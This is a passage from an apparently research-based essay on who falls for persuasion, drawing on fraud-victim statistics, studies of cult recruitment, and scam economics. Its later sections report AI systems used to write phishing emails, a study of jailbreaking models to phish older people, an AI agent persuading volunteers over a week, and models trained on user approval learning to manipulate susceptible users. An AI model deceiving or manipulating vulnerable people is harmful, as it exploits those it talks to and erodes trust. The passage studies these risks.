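The figures for dementia show how low exposure can hide susceptibility. Only 19 of the 82 participants with dementia took or made a call, but 15 of those 19 (79%) went along. Among people without dementia who took or made a call, 91 of 184 (49%) went along. Dementia therefore seems to have lowered resistance considerably, although 19 people is a very small sample. But because people with dementia were less likely to come to the phone, the share of all participants with dementia who went along was only slightly higher than the share of everyone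 else (18% and 16%). Of the 106 people who went along, 91 did not have dementia.

*Practical judgment in aging* suggests that the risk of fraud may peak partway through cognitive decline. People who felt their thinking was getting worse but had no diagnosed impairment scored worst on measures of susceptibility, though the differences in scam susceptibility between groups were not statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that these people still manage their own affairs but have begun to lose some judgment. Someone with advanced dementia may be easier to deceive, but a relative may control their bank account.

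### Loneliness and having nobody to ask

Evidence on social factors is less consistent. Loneliness recurred in the FINRA Foundation survey, but it made no visible difference in the staged telephone scam, and low social support explained very little in the surveys by Yang and colleagues.

Loneliness may matter partly because it increases exposure to scams. In the FINRA Foundation survey, lonely people were more likely to respond to promises of a reward, but once they had responded, they were no more likely to lose money. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 934 people whom postal inspectors had identified as victims of mail fraud. Lonelier people reported more incidents, as did people who answered calls from unknown numbers, talked with telemarketers or opened every piece of mail. A lonely person who answers the phone more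 often will encounter more scammers, even if they are no easier to deceive than anyone else.

Having nobody to consult works differently, because it leaves no one to stop the scam once it has begun. A daughter who hears about the "tax officer" on the phone can stop it in a minute. Lonely people often have nobody to consult, but a busy executive who keeps an investment secret from a spouse also gets no second opinion. In the FINRA Foundation survey, people who chose not to discuss a promised reward were more likely to lose money.

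Bereavement can produce several of these conditions at once. A new widow may have lost the one person who would have told her that a scam letter looked wrong. She may also welcome a friendly caller more than she would have a year earlier. She is probably getting unfamiliar messages from banks and pension offices, so one more does not stand out. These studies did not measure bereavement, so this is an inference from their findings on loneliness and advice. The closest finding is that married people were less likely to lose money to promised rewards.

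Social and cognitive problems may also compound each other. *Cognitive Impairment as A Vulnerability for Exploitation*, a review, cites studies in which depression and susceptibility to undue influence made people in cognitive decline more likely to be exploited. It also lists isolation, poor physical health and worries about retirement among the risk factors. Someone with mild memory loss may be much safer with an attentive family than living alone.

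### Timing and pressure

People who are usually careful can also fall for a scam that reaches them at the wrong moment. One participant in the FINRA Foundation survey, who might have hung up on another day, was having computer trouble when a call came in with "Apple" on the caller ID.

A scammer does not need to know who is having computer trouble. Suppose one person in 500 has it on any given day. A scammer who phones 100,000 people at random will reach about 200 of them, and the next day's calls will reach a largely different 200. Those people have no lasting trait in common, so a researcher who studied their personalities afterward would find very little that set them apart.

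Time pressure makes people more susceptible because it keeps them from using the judgment they have. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, telephones older people who have lost money to scammers posing as its staff. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), these people often describe threats of legal action that made them act before they could think or consult family and friends. Even victims with close family and friends may therefore be temporarily isolated.

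The wording of the message matters too. University of Florida psychologists report in The Conversation that phishing emails appealing to the urge to return a favor worked better on older adults, while emails about a limited offer worked better on younger ones. They also report that a negative mood can make people better at detecting lies, so distress does not always make a person easier to deceive.

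*The psychology of scams* (Office of Fair Trading, 2009), a British study, describes a modest chance of falling for a scam as "an inevitable by-product of the processes that enable normal economic life to continue." People who thoroughly checked every bill and every caller would lose little to fraud, but they would have very little time for anything else.

### Does age matter?

Older people appear to lose money to scams less often than younger people, but they lose more when it happens. Pew Research Center (2025) found that about three-quarters of American adults under 65 had experienced an online scam or attack, compared with 66% of those 65 and older. In the same survey, about a quarter of adults under 30 had lost money this way, compared with 15% of those 65 and older. In a national survey by Yang and colleagues, people under 50 reported more exploitation than older people, by about 0.8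 standard deviations. In the FTC's 2024 complaint data, people over 60 also reported losses at a lower rate than younger adults.

Older victims may be less willing to admit a loss, which would account for some of the gap. But for the two age groups in Pew's survey to have actually lost money at the same rate, about 40% of older victims would have had to forget or conceal their losses, and more if some young victims did the same.

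The size of losses follows the opposite pattern. In 2024, the median loss reported to the FTC was about $417 for people in their 20s and $1,000 for people in their 70s, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. For people 80 and over, the FTC puts it at $1,650. AARP notes that older people tend to have more to lose. A retired teacher with $300,000 in savings and a student with $600 may be equally easy to deceive, but the teacher can lose far more.

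Some experiments do find that older people are easier to fool. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* tested 182 people aged 18 to 90 and found that susceptibility to phishing rose with age in both a laboratory task and a more realistic one. The rise was greatest among older people who had both weaker working memory and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. These results are compatible with the surveys, because younger people may meet more scams in everyday life, for instance by shopping online more, and an experiment removes that difference.

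Age also affects which scams people fall for. The FTC found that people over 60 were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam, and nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a prize or lottery scam. They were less likely to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams. Age helps predict which scams someone will fall for and how much they will lose, but it is a poor guide to whether they will lose money at all.

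### Repeat victims and large losses

If a stable group of highly susceptible people exists, its members should appear repeatedly in scammers' own records. In *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, DeLiema and Langton (2021) analyzed records that American postal inspectors had seized from four mail fraud organizations. They counted more than 2 million victims. The 10,000 who responded most often did so between 82 and 562 times each. These victims were 78 years old on average and had lost about $4,700 each, or roughly $8 to $57 per response.

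One badly timed letter can't explain why someone would pay a scammer 82 times, so these people are the best evidence that a persistently susceptible group exists, though they make up less than 0.5% of the victims in the records. Age had a much milder effect among victims in general. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) used similar records on nearly 1 million people and found that, compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk of falling victim again, and those in their 20s had a 24% lower risk.

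People can also be scammed repeatedly because scammers contact them more often. Someone who has paid once may receive many more letters, since scammers look for people who respond. Past victims are not always easier to deceive. In the staged telephone scam, 6.7% of those who went along reported a previous fraud, compared with 12.6% of the skeptics, though this difference could be due to chance.

Some people are more prone to online scams and attacks than others. According to Pew Research Center, 22% of American adults had experienced three or more of the six types it asked about. Marketplace (2025) reports that 73% had experienced at least one. If the six types were equally common and struck independently of one another, only about 9% of people would have experienced three or more. The difference could come from some people spending more time online. The most common type was fraudulent charges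 on a credit or debit card, which a thief can make without persuading the cardholder of anything.

The money lost is even more concentrated than the incidents. Of the people who reported a fraud loss to the FTC and its partners in 2024, 13% had lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the money lost. Among people over 60, losses above $100,000 made up 5% of loss reports and 68% of the money lost.

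The people who fall for scams most often are largely different from those who lose the most money. The 10,000 most frequent mail fraud victims together lost about $47 million over many years. In 2024 alone, 5,125 reports of people over 60 losing more than $100,000 added up to roughly $1.6 billion. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries*, a review, describes a similar division between a small group of chronic victims, who repeatedly lose small sums, and a larger group who lose large sums once or a few times. The chronic victims fit well with the idea of a low threshold for persuasion. Someone who loses their savings to an elaborate fake investment may have a fairly high threshold but have met a very skilled persuader.

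### Who is missing from the data

Most victims never tell the authorities. According to Marketplace, about three-quarters of people who had lost money to an online scam told Pew they had not reported it to law enforcement. The true share is probably higher, since people who hide a loss from the police may also hide it from a survey. The FTC cites research that matched fraudulent companies' customer records with complaints about those companies. Only 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, depending on what it assumes about reporting.

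Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. Reported losses among people over 60 rose fourfold between 2020 and 2024, but changes in reporting can raise the numbers too. Two economists found that after the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, the number of reports rose substantially, and the share filed by older adults increased the most.

Many studies also rely on people who chose to take part. The FINRA Foundation survey compared victims with people who had spotted a scam and reported it. Those people were probably more alert than average, which could exaggerate the benefit of knowing about scams. Yang and colleagues used paid online panels, which are unlikely to include many people with severe cognitive impairment. For *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) avoided relying on complaints by writing to people whose payments to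 scammers had been intercepted by postal inspectors. But only 23% replied, and the most ashamed or confused victims may have been the least likely to.

Scammers also contact some people more than others, which makes it hard to separate a low threshold for persuasion from frequent exposure. People 80 and over reported far more losses to scams that began with a phone call than with any other form of contact, while older adults as a whole reported the most losses to scams that began on social media. If scammers call older people more often, many of them could become victims without being easier to persuade. The staged scam helps with this problem because the researchers approached everyone in the same way, though most people avoided it by not answering the phone.

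### Predicting the next victim

These factors help predict who will fall for a scam, but only slightly. Scam awareness was the best predictor in the staged experiment. If its scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who went along with the agent would have lower awareness than a randomly chosen skeptic about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if awareness were unrelated to how people responded.

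Victims are easier to predict within a narrow group and for a particular type of scam. A 78-year-old who has already sent money to a lottery scammer 50 times will very probably do so again. But such a history is little help in predicting who will lose their savings to a fake trading platform, whose victims may be wealthier, better educated and more confident.

Evidence from fraud supports a weak form of the claim that AI persuasion would affect the most susceptible people first, since some causes of susceptibility are visible in advance. But the gap between vulnerable people and everyone else may be much smaller than the claim's supporters imagine. In the threshold model, the staged scam's rates of 79% for people with dementia and 49% for others imply that the average threshold was about 0.8 standard deviations lower for people with dementia, compared with the gap of 3 standard deviations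 assumed in the earlier illustration.

The difference strongly affects who the first victims would be. Suppose again that 1% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and that its persuasive strength is 4 standard deviations below the other users' average threshold. With a gap of 3 standard deviations, about 98% of the cases come from the vulnerable group. With a gap of 0.8, there are only about 38 cases per million users, and about 31 of them are people nobody had considered vulnerable. Each vulnerable user is still some 20 times as likely to be affected as anyone else, but there are too few vulnerable users to make up most of the cases.

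The comparison included only 19 people with dementia, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. At the upper end, the vulnerable group would supply more than half of the first cases. Dementia is also only one form of vulnerability, and a phone call lasts a few minutes. A person in a psychotic episode who talks to a chatbot every night for weeks might differ from other users far more.

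## Who joins high-control groups, and why?

A high-control group, often called a cult, regulates much of its members' lives and makes it hard to leave. It can work on a recruit for weeks and keep them for years, whereas a scam call lasts a few minutes. Members may give up a career, their savings and most contact with their families, which is a much bigger change than paying a false bill. If some people are easy to influence in general, we would expect to find many of them in these groups.

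Researchers know most about the Unification Church, a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Its young Western converts, nicknamed Moonies, raised money on the streets for long hours and married partners Moon chose for them. The British sociologist Eileen Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, recalls that many parents could explain this only as brainwashing. Some paid large sums to people who kidnapped their adult children and "deprogrammed" them.

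### How few people join

Barker had tested the parents' explanation in the late 1970s for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). The movement gave her a complete list of its British members, so she could choose interviewees at random, and a public research council funded her work. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the movement's centers for days or weeks at a time, according to Barker (2011). BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists her samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them.

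The workshops were residential weekends over which the movement had almost complete control. Guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk to one another without a member present. A member often went with them to the bathroom. Barker reasoned that if this environment were irresistible, everyone who went through it would join. *In God's Name* reports that 90% of the more than 1,000 guests she studied did not join.

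The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got a similar result when he followed people through the movement's 21-day workshop sequences in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). The table shows his figures beside those for Barker's guests, which come from Sexton's *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984), a review of her book.

| Out of every 100 people who attended a two-day workshop | Barker | Galanter |
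|---|---|---|
| Stayed on for further workshops | – | 29 |
| Joined | 10 (for more than a week) | 9 |
| Were full-time members two years later | 4 | – |

Most people who visited a Moonie center never went on to a workshop. The economist Laurence Iannaccone, in a passage reproduced in an archived article on *The Making of a Moonie*, says that fewer than one in 200 visitors were still in the movement two years later. About 4% of workshop guests were still members after two years, so at most about one visitor in eight can have gone on to a workshop. Iannaccone's figure for workshop guests who joined for more than a week, "fewer than 25%," is much less precise than Sexton's 10%.

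In the threshold model, a success rate below one in 200 puts the movement's strength at least 2.6 standard deviations below the average visitor's threshold. That is close to the 3 standard deviations assumed earlier for a gifted cult leader.

Barker also found that most people who joined the movement eventually left it without deprogrammers or any other outside help. A quarter of a century later, most of the first group of children raised in it had left too. In the late 1970s and 1980s the movement probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West, and in Britain it had a few hundred at most.

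These numbers are very low for a supposedly irresistible technique, but high for the effect of a single weekend. Few speakers can expect one listener in 25 to be working for them full time two years later. However, the guests were not typical of the public, because they had already agreed to give up a weekend, and those who became members had much more contact with the group after that.

### Four explanations

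One popular explanation is that people who join high-control groups were already ill. For *Cult membership* (2017), Rousselet and colleagues interviewed 31 former members, assuming that people become committed to such groups somewhat as others become addicted. They found similarities, including that members stay despite the damage. These similarities don't show that members were ill before they joined, because a person can start behaving like an addict once inside a group.

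Recruits' histories give this explanation only weak support. Mallett (2000), in *A Qualitative Study of the Experiences of Former Bible-based Cult Members*, reviews American research in which about one in three recruits had sought therapy or counseling before joining, compared with one in four people in general. Only 5% or 6% of that third had major psychological difficulties, which would be about 2% of all recruits. Another study in the review found no significant difference in psychological or family background between former members of the Boston Church of Christ and former members of two more mainstream churches.

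The rest of that third were mostly depressed after a loss or struggling with the sexual and career problems of their age. These figures, from the psychologist Margaret Singer and a co-author, fit Singer's view that people are most open to recruitment when they are lonely or between stages of life. Barker's converts had often been through a "dip" in happiness and self-confidence, somewhat later in life than most people do. Loneliness also came up repeatedly among fraud victims.

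But many people are lonely or between stages of life, and very few of them join anything. Suppose a quarter of workshop guests are lonely, and loneliness doubles a guest's chance of being a member two years later. If 4% of all guests are members by then, 6.4% of lonely guests and 3.2% of the others would be members. Loneliness would be a cause of joining, yet about 94% of lonely guests would not be members.

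The sociologists John Lofland, Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued instead that people usually join because they have, or soon form, close ties to members, and that they come to believe what their friends believe. Galanter's results support this. Compared with people who stayed past the first weekend but later dropped out, those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group. They accepted the movement's creed no more strongly and felt no closer to the group. Of two guests who found the teaching equally convincing, the one with a close family might therefore be more likely to leave.

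People may also join because they like what the group stands for. The converts Barker studied were disproportionately white, middle-class young people who wanted to improve the world and were often looking for a religious way to do it. She thinks observers have often ignored the appeal of Moon's teaching itself. Mallett, who interviewed ten former members of Bible-based groups, lists an idealistic, searching disposition among the main predictors of joining, along with existing religious convictions and active recruitment.

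The ideals could be very vague, however. When Barker asked people what their ideals had been when the movement approached them, the answer that best separated converts from everyone else was "'Something' but did not know what." Sexton notes that 18% of American members admitted joining before they realized it was Moon's church, so his teaching can hardly have first attracted those members.

All of these causes except illness appear in a case Barker describes. A woman she calls Amy, well educated and in her early twenties, wanted to get away from an overbearing father but did not feel ready to live on her own. She had lost faith in traditional religion, was interested in yoga and wanted to do something about injustice. She answered an advertisement for yoga classes and found that the group behind them also ran schools for orphans. She took more classes and eventually moved in. Some years later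 she went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers reach different conclusions partly because they study different people. Psychiatric Times' *clinical update cults* points out that clinicians meet the members who came to harm. Suppose 20% of the people who join a group are already mentally ill, and that half of them seek treatment after leaving, compared with 10% of the others. More than half of the former members in treatment would then have been ill before they joined, even though only 20% of all joiners were.

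Clinical experience may still shape what psychologists believe about people who join. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 Italian psychologists. Nearly half had met people involved in high-control groups through their work. The psychologists mostly described members as vulnerable, suggestible and in need of belonging. From their own review of the research, Tinelli and colleagues conclude that not all joiners have an existing mental illness, and that joining depends on both the person's situation and what the group offers.

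Surveys of current members have a different bias, because they overrepresent people who stay. If 100 people join a group each year, and 60 of them leave after one year while 40 stay for ten, the group will have about 460 members at any time. About 87% of them will be people who stay for ten years, even though 60% of those who join leave after one. A researcher who interviews current members will therefore learn mostly about people who suit the group, rather than those it persuaded only briefly.

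Former members also have to reconstruct their reasons for joining. A woman who has lost ten years to a group may find it easier to believe that it tricked her than that she liked it. Current members have good reason to remember joining freely. In an article published by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, a researcher with nearly two decades in the field says that people who leave on bad terms tend to give a more negative account, and emphasize the bad parts even more if the people around them also condemn the group. Mallett similarly criticizes the whole literature on members' earlier lives for relying on memory and often lacking a comparison group.

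Workshop studies largely avoid these problems because researchers count everyone who attends and can test them before anyone knows who will join. But these studies mostly cover one movement in the 1970s.

A recent study illustrates how much the sample matters. For *Do Prior Religious Beliefs Play A Role in Cult Susceptibility?*, Williams and Raghavan (2026) interviewed 115 former members of many different groups, found through online support groups and other participants. Participants had to have spent about a year or more in a group, and the average was almost 20 years. Most of the people who joined the Unification Church after Barker's workshops were no longer full-time members after two years, so a study like this would include relatively few people like them.

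To the researchers' surprise, 52 of the 115 had grown up in a group and had never chosen to join. Treating all former members as recruits would count these people as easy to persuade, when they may have been members only because of their parents. Of the 63 who joined later, 84% had a religious background, which Williams and Raghavan compare with the 77% of Americans who have a formal religion. In a sample of 63, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also between the participants' upbringing and other people's present beliefs, and many people who grow up religious later stop being religious. The researchers acknowledge that religious belief may have no effect on susceptibility, and that abusive leaders may simply recruit from a mostly religious population.

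### The dispute over brainwashing

Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA employee, introduced the word "brainwashing" to Western readers as a translation of a Chinese expression. Psychologists and psychiatrists took up the idea in the 1950s to explain how Chinese captors had indoctrinated American prisoners in the Korean War. In the version later applied to religious groups, the captors break down a person's identity, impose a new one and then make it last.

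*Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) attributes part of the dispute over brainwashing to the word's two meanings. Some writers use it for a psychological condition in which a person has lost their individuality, and others use it for a program of isolation, forced confession, punishment, hard labor and intense study. A group can run such a program without producing the condition, so evidence that most people resist does not prove that nobody tried to coerce them.

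Barker's figures refute the claim that the Unification Church had a technique that was both irresistible and irreversible. She regards "brainwashing" as little more than a metaphor that expresses dislike of a conversion without explaining it. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson observes that brainwashing theory offered an appealing alternative to the idea that young people had joined by choice. According to an essay published by CESNUR, an Italian center for the study of new religions, most scholars who have researched the subject think their results contradict the theory.

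People on this side have often cited the American Psychological Association (APA), whose position was more cautious than they suggest. In the 1980s the APA set up a task force under Singer to study deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In a May 11, 1987 memo, one of the APA's boards rejected the task force's report because it lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the APA required. One outside reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher, said that there were no good, hard data in this area. Another, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing and that psychologists should admit how little they knew about persuasion and control. But in the same memo, the board said it did not have enough information to take a position (American Psychological Association, 1987).

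In February of that year, the APA had joined a brief to the California Supreme Court in a case against the Unification Church. The brief said that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religious movements. The APA withdrew from the brief in March after a narrow vote. An internal review that Fowler and Bigg (1989) sent to a colleague outside the association says the APA withdrew for procedural reasons, because the task force had not yet reported. The APA told the court that it was not endorsing the opposite view.

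Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, spent two months looking for the 1987 memo after reading repeatedly that it had declared brainwashing unscientific. They concluded that the APA had rejected a report, not the idea of brainwashing. A member of Singer's task force told them that someone had handed him a copy of the memo without its last paragraph during a legal deposition. The APA's 1987 decisions are therefore poor evidence for either side.

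Researchers who believe that some groups coerce their members now often call this "group psychological abuse." Tinelli and colleagues define it as a sustained effort by leaders and other members to dominate people, reshape their identity and keep them dependent. The methods include isolating members, controlling their information and private lives, abusing them emotionally and presenting the leader as a unique authority. On this account, members still make choices, but the group has narrowed their options so much that handing over their savings feels like a free and sensible decision. The theory does not predict that most guests at a weekend workshop will join, so low recruitment rates are not evidence against it.

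Both camps have interests in the outcome. Kent and Lindquist note that scholars from each camp have testified as expert witnesses, which can become a lucrative career, and that some groups sponsor research or hire scholars as consultants. One camp also worries about governments restricting religious freedom, while the other worries about leaders exploiting their followers.

Barker and her critics agree on more of the facts than their argument over the label suggests. Barker rejects the label but describes a trainer who starved, exhausted, frightened and sexually abused Amy. Her critics accept that most people walk away from recruiters. The two sides still disagree about whether a person in Amy's position acts freely, which recruitment figures can't settle.

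### Timing and fit

Whether someone joins a high-control group seems to depend more on when the group reaches them and whether that particular group suits them than on a lasting tendency to be easily led. Barker found no sign that converts were especially suggestible. In her questionnaires, British members resembled other British people more than they resembled European or American members.

As with scams, the same person may be open to an approach at one time and not at another. Amy might have ignored the yoga advertisement if she had seen it after settling into a career. But the evidence for this comes mostly from people's memories. None of these studies tested it directly by approaching the same people at different points in their lives.

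The evidence on fit between a group and a person's upbringing is a little more concrete. In Williams and Raghavan's 2026 interviews, seven of the ten joiners with no religious upbringing chose groups with no religious basis, such as self-help or political groups, and 21 of the 46 with a Christian background joined Christian groups. On average, these 21 joined at about age 22 and stayed for almost 17 years, while people whose group did not match their upbringing joined at about 25 and stayed for about 12 years. The numbers are small and the study included no statistical tests, but familiarity may make a group easier to enter and harder to leave.

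CREST's article gives more everyday examples. Vegetarians are more likely to take an interest in a new Hindu or Jain group, and young Black people may feel more at home among Rastafarians. Barker thinks that Amy, who gave years of her life to one group, would have turned down most others.

This fits the view that different persuaders win over different people better than it fits the view that people fall on a single scale of susceptibility. It doesn't establish that view, because nobody has offered the same people a choice of many groups and counted how often their choices overlapped.

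### Long contact and isolation

High-control groups seem to influence people more through months of contact than through any particular message. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes a weekend she spent at a Moonie camp in Northern California, posing as a young woman who had wandered in. She had expected too little sleep and poor food, but she slept and ate well. She thought the lectures were ridiculous, and her beliefs did not change.

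She played volleyball, sang and helped with a talent show, while members constantly praised her. She knew they called this "love bombing," but she enjoyed it anyway. By Sunday she had grown fond of two of the women and felt guilty for deceiving them. The abuses she had read about no longer seemed important to her. When a friend picked her up, she said, "Remind me again what's so bad about the Moonies."

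Galanti concluded that affection comes first and keeps people around long enough for their beliefs to change. She compared this to a summer of fieldwork in Guatemala, where nobody was trying to convert her, yet after a month she could no longer remember her husband's voice and had begun to judge prices by local standards. This is one person's account, and she went home after the weekend, but it is consistent with Galanter's finding that belief alone did not determine who joined.

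Groups also draw people in through small steps. Tinelli and colleagues describe a typical path from an introductory meeting to a longer seminar and then a residential stay, with each step making the next seem less drastic. People with doubts tend to leave early, so those who remain are surrounded by people who all seem convinced, which makes their own doubts harder to trust.

Isolation then cuts members off from people who might disagree. Amy's group taught her that her family belonged to the enemy, and when two members became close, its leaders might send them to different parts of the world. She was lonely even though she was always with other people. She came to believe that she had nowhere else to go, and when she expressed doubts, her superiors told her to stop intellectualizing and surrender more fully. The worst abuse took place only after this, when she went to the remote training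 center in South America. If someone had asked her to hijack a plane when she attended her first yoga class, she would presumably have refused.

A persuader's strength in one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what it could do over a year. Two people who would respond identically to a single message could end up persuaded to very different degrees if one of them spends every evening with the persuader and has no one else to talk to.

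A chatbot can talk to a user every evening, and some people use one as a substitute for company, but it can't send a user's friends abroad or move the user to a remote camp. Unless it can persuade users to withdraw from other people, its influence may grow fastest among those who were already isolated when they started using it.

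## Do persuaders seek out susceptible people?

The threshold model assumes that a source of influence reaches everyone equally, but many persuaders choose whom to approach. One who concentrates on susceptible people will affect them first, even if their skill at persuasion never improves. Scammers have worked this way for years. Experiments show that AI models can also treat susceptible people differently, because of how developers trained them or what a business told them to do.

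### Why scam emails are so implausible

Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, tried to explain why emails offering strangers a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, even though many people already associated the country with this scam. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. The scammers invent the rest of the story, so they could just as easily claim to be writing from another country, such as Portugal.

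Herley's explanation is that sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to correspond with each person who replies. Most people who answer a believable email eventually realize it is a scam or refuse to send the money, and the effort spent on them is wasted. An outlandish email puts these people off at the start, so anyone who still replies is probably unusually gullible.

Suppose that pursuing someone who will never pay costs the scammer C, and that pursuing someone who will pay brings a net gain of G. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

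d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of those people who will pay. If 1% of them will pay, the gain from each success has to be more than 99 times the cost of each failure.

In an example with invented numbers, a scammer can send a million people either a plausible email or an outlandish one. Each victim pays $2,000, and the 10 people who would fall for the outlandish email would also fall for the plausible one.

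| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 2,000 | 100 |
| People who end up paying | 20 | 10 |
| Money received | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $40 in labor | –$40,000 | $16,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 in labor | $38,000 | $19,900 |

When each reply costs $40, the scammer breaks even only if at least 2% of the people who reply pay. Only 1% of those who answer the plausible email pay, compared with 10% of those who answer the outlandish one. The plausible email would bring in twice as many victims but lose money, so the ten extra people it could have fooled are safe.

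The protection is stronger when potential victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who will pay. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 82% of those people, but if only 1% would pay, the figure falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims about 24-fold.

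Herley did not have access to scammers' accounts or compare the results of different emails, so his explanation fits the facts but is untested. Scammers may have copied emails that seemed to work. Besides being gullible, the ideal target must have money and nobody who would stop the payment.

### What cheap AI labor changes

If a chatbot handles the correspondence for $1 per reply, as in the last row of the table, the plausible email becomes the better choice. The number of victims doubles, and half of them are people who would have ignored the outlandish email. The switch happens once the cost per reply falls below about $10.50.

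In this example the chatbot is no more persuasive than the person it replaced, since the same share of people who reply end up paying. Yet harm has spread from the most gullible people to somewhat less gullible ones. In the threshold model, a growing share of victims from outside the vulnerable group was a possible sign that a chatbot had become more persuasive, but cheaper labor can produce the same pattern.

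In *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted that chatbots would enlarge the pool of scam victims, because a subtle, adaptable scammer can fool many more people than a story about a Nigerian king can. They argued that scams had been limited by the labor of talking people into paying, not by the number of replies, and that chatbots could do that work in every language at any hour.

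Defenders can use cheap labor too. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) describes Chatterbox, an AI system that engages with scammers, because scams that involve weeks of conversation are otherwise very hard to investigate at scale. Herley suggested feeding scammers decoys who look promising but never pay. If 400 decoys answered the outlandish email in the example, a scammer paying $40 per reply would lose the entire $16,000 profit, but one paying $1 per reply would lose only $400.

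### Evidence from AI-assisted scams

Researchers have measured the falling cost of the first message better than the cost of what follows. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people recruited in and around universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would track whether they clicked a link. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personalized email. The AI-written emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

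The AI tool took about one minute of human time per email, and the experts took 30 minutes. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an expert would make $1.20 an hour from such emails, after subtracting the time spent, valued at the world's average hourly wage. With the AI tool, the figure would be $98. These estimates assume that 2.35% of clicks bring in money, a rate borrowed from legitimate online marketing because no credible figure exists for fraud.

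The estimates also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which is the cost that matters in Herley's model. They show that AI makes a good opening message much cheaper, but not that it makes the whole scam cheaper. More than half of a fairly well-educated group clicked, so a personalized email did not need an unusually susceptible recipient to get a click. The tool used models from 2024, and a newer system might well do better.

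In a similar test on older people, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. Reuters, which helped run the test, compared the 11% with a 5.8% success rate in companies' tests on their own employees (reprinted by Carrier Management, 2025). But the 5.8% is a share of emails, and most of the older volunteers received more than one, so the comparable figure for them is about 4.5%.

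The test had no younger group and no emails written by people, so it can't show that older people are easier to fool or that AI fools them better than people do. The journalists had also picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to succeed. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on an email offering discounts could not explain why, and told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount.

Romance scams are a better test of whether AI can do the slow work of building trust. The scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) is based on interviews with 145 people who had worked on these scams in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking victims whom criminal groups had forced to take part. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% spent their time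 making contact and building trust, largely by following scripts.

These operations choose their targets deliberately. In the first few conversations, workers have to find out a person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team uses the answers to decide whether to continue. They look for people who have money and seem lonely, eager to connect and not very skeptical. They drop people who rarely reply, keep raising doubts or have little money. A lonely man with no savings may be very easy to persuade and still never become a victim, which may help explain why well-paid people often lose money to fake investments.

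Scam groups were using AI routinely by 2025. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Three former forced workers told Reuters much the same. But no insider described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still took over to get the money, and insiders said that forced labor was cheaper than paying for AI. These groups had therefore already made long conversations cheap before chatbots arrived, by using unpaid workers. Gressel and colleagues expect AI to replace much of this labor as the price of AI falls.

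They also tested whether AI could do the work. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other an AI agent, and both followed a plan based on scammers' manuals. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI agent more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

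The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part as part of their job, so they were probably less skilled and less motivated than real scammers. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI agent recommended a productivity app. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the volunteers were mostly graduates who had not been selected for being lonely or gullible, and nearly half of them did what the AI agent asked.

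### Models trained on users' approval

Scammers look for susceptible people deliberately, but an AI model can learn to single them out without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which studied the effects of training a model to earn a thumbs-up from its users. This kind of training appeals to developers because the ratings are free and satisfied users tend to come back.

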